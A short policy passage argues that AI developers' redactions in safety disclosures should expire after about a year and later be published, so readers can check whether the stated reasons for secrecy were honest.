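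A fixed expiry date for secrecy would help. The Frontier Model Forum suggests 12 months for weaknesses, and the same period could apply to redactions. Most rivals would gain much less from a year-old training detail because AI methods improve quickly. Some information, such as a recipe for a biological weapon, would still be too dangerous to release, so an independent reviewer would need the power to extend the period.

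SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to keep redacted material for five years, but their redaction clauses do not require anyone to publish it later. A developer could promise to do so. Readers in late 2027 could then see what it had redacted in 2026 and judge whether its reasons had been honest. That would be too late to influence decisions made in 2026, but a company that expected this check would have less reason to call an embarrassing fact a danger to the public.
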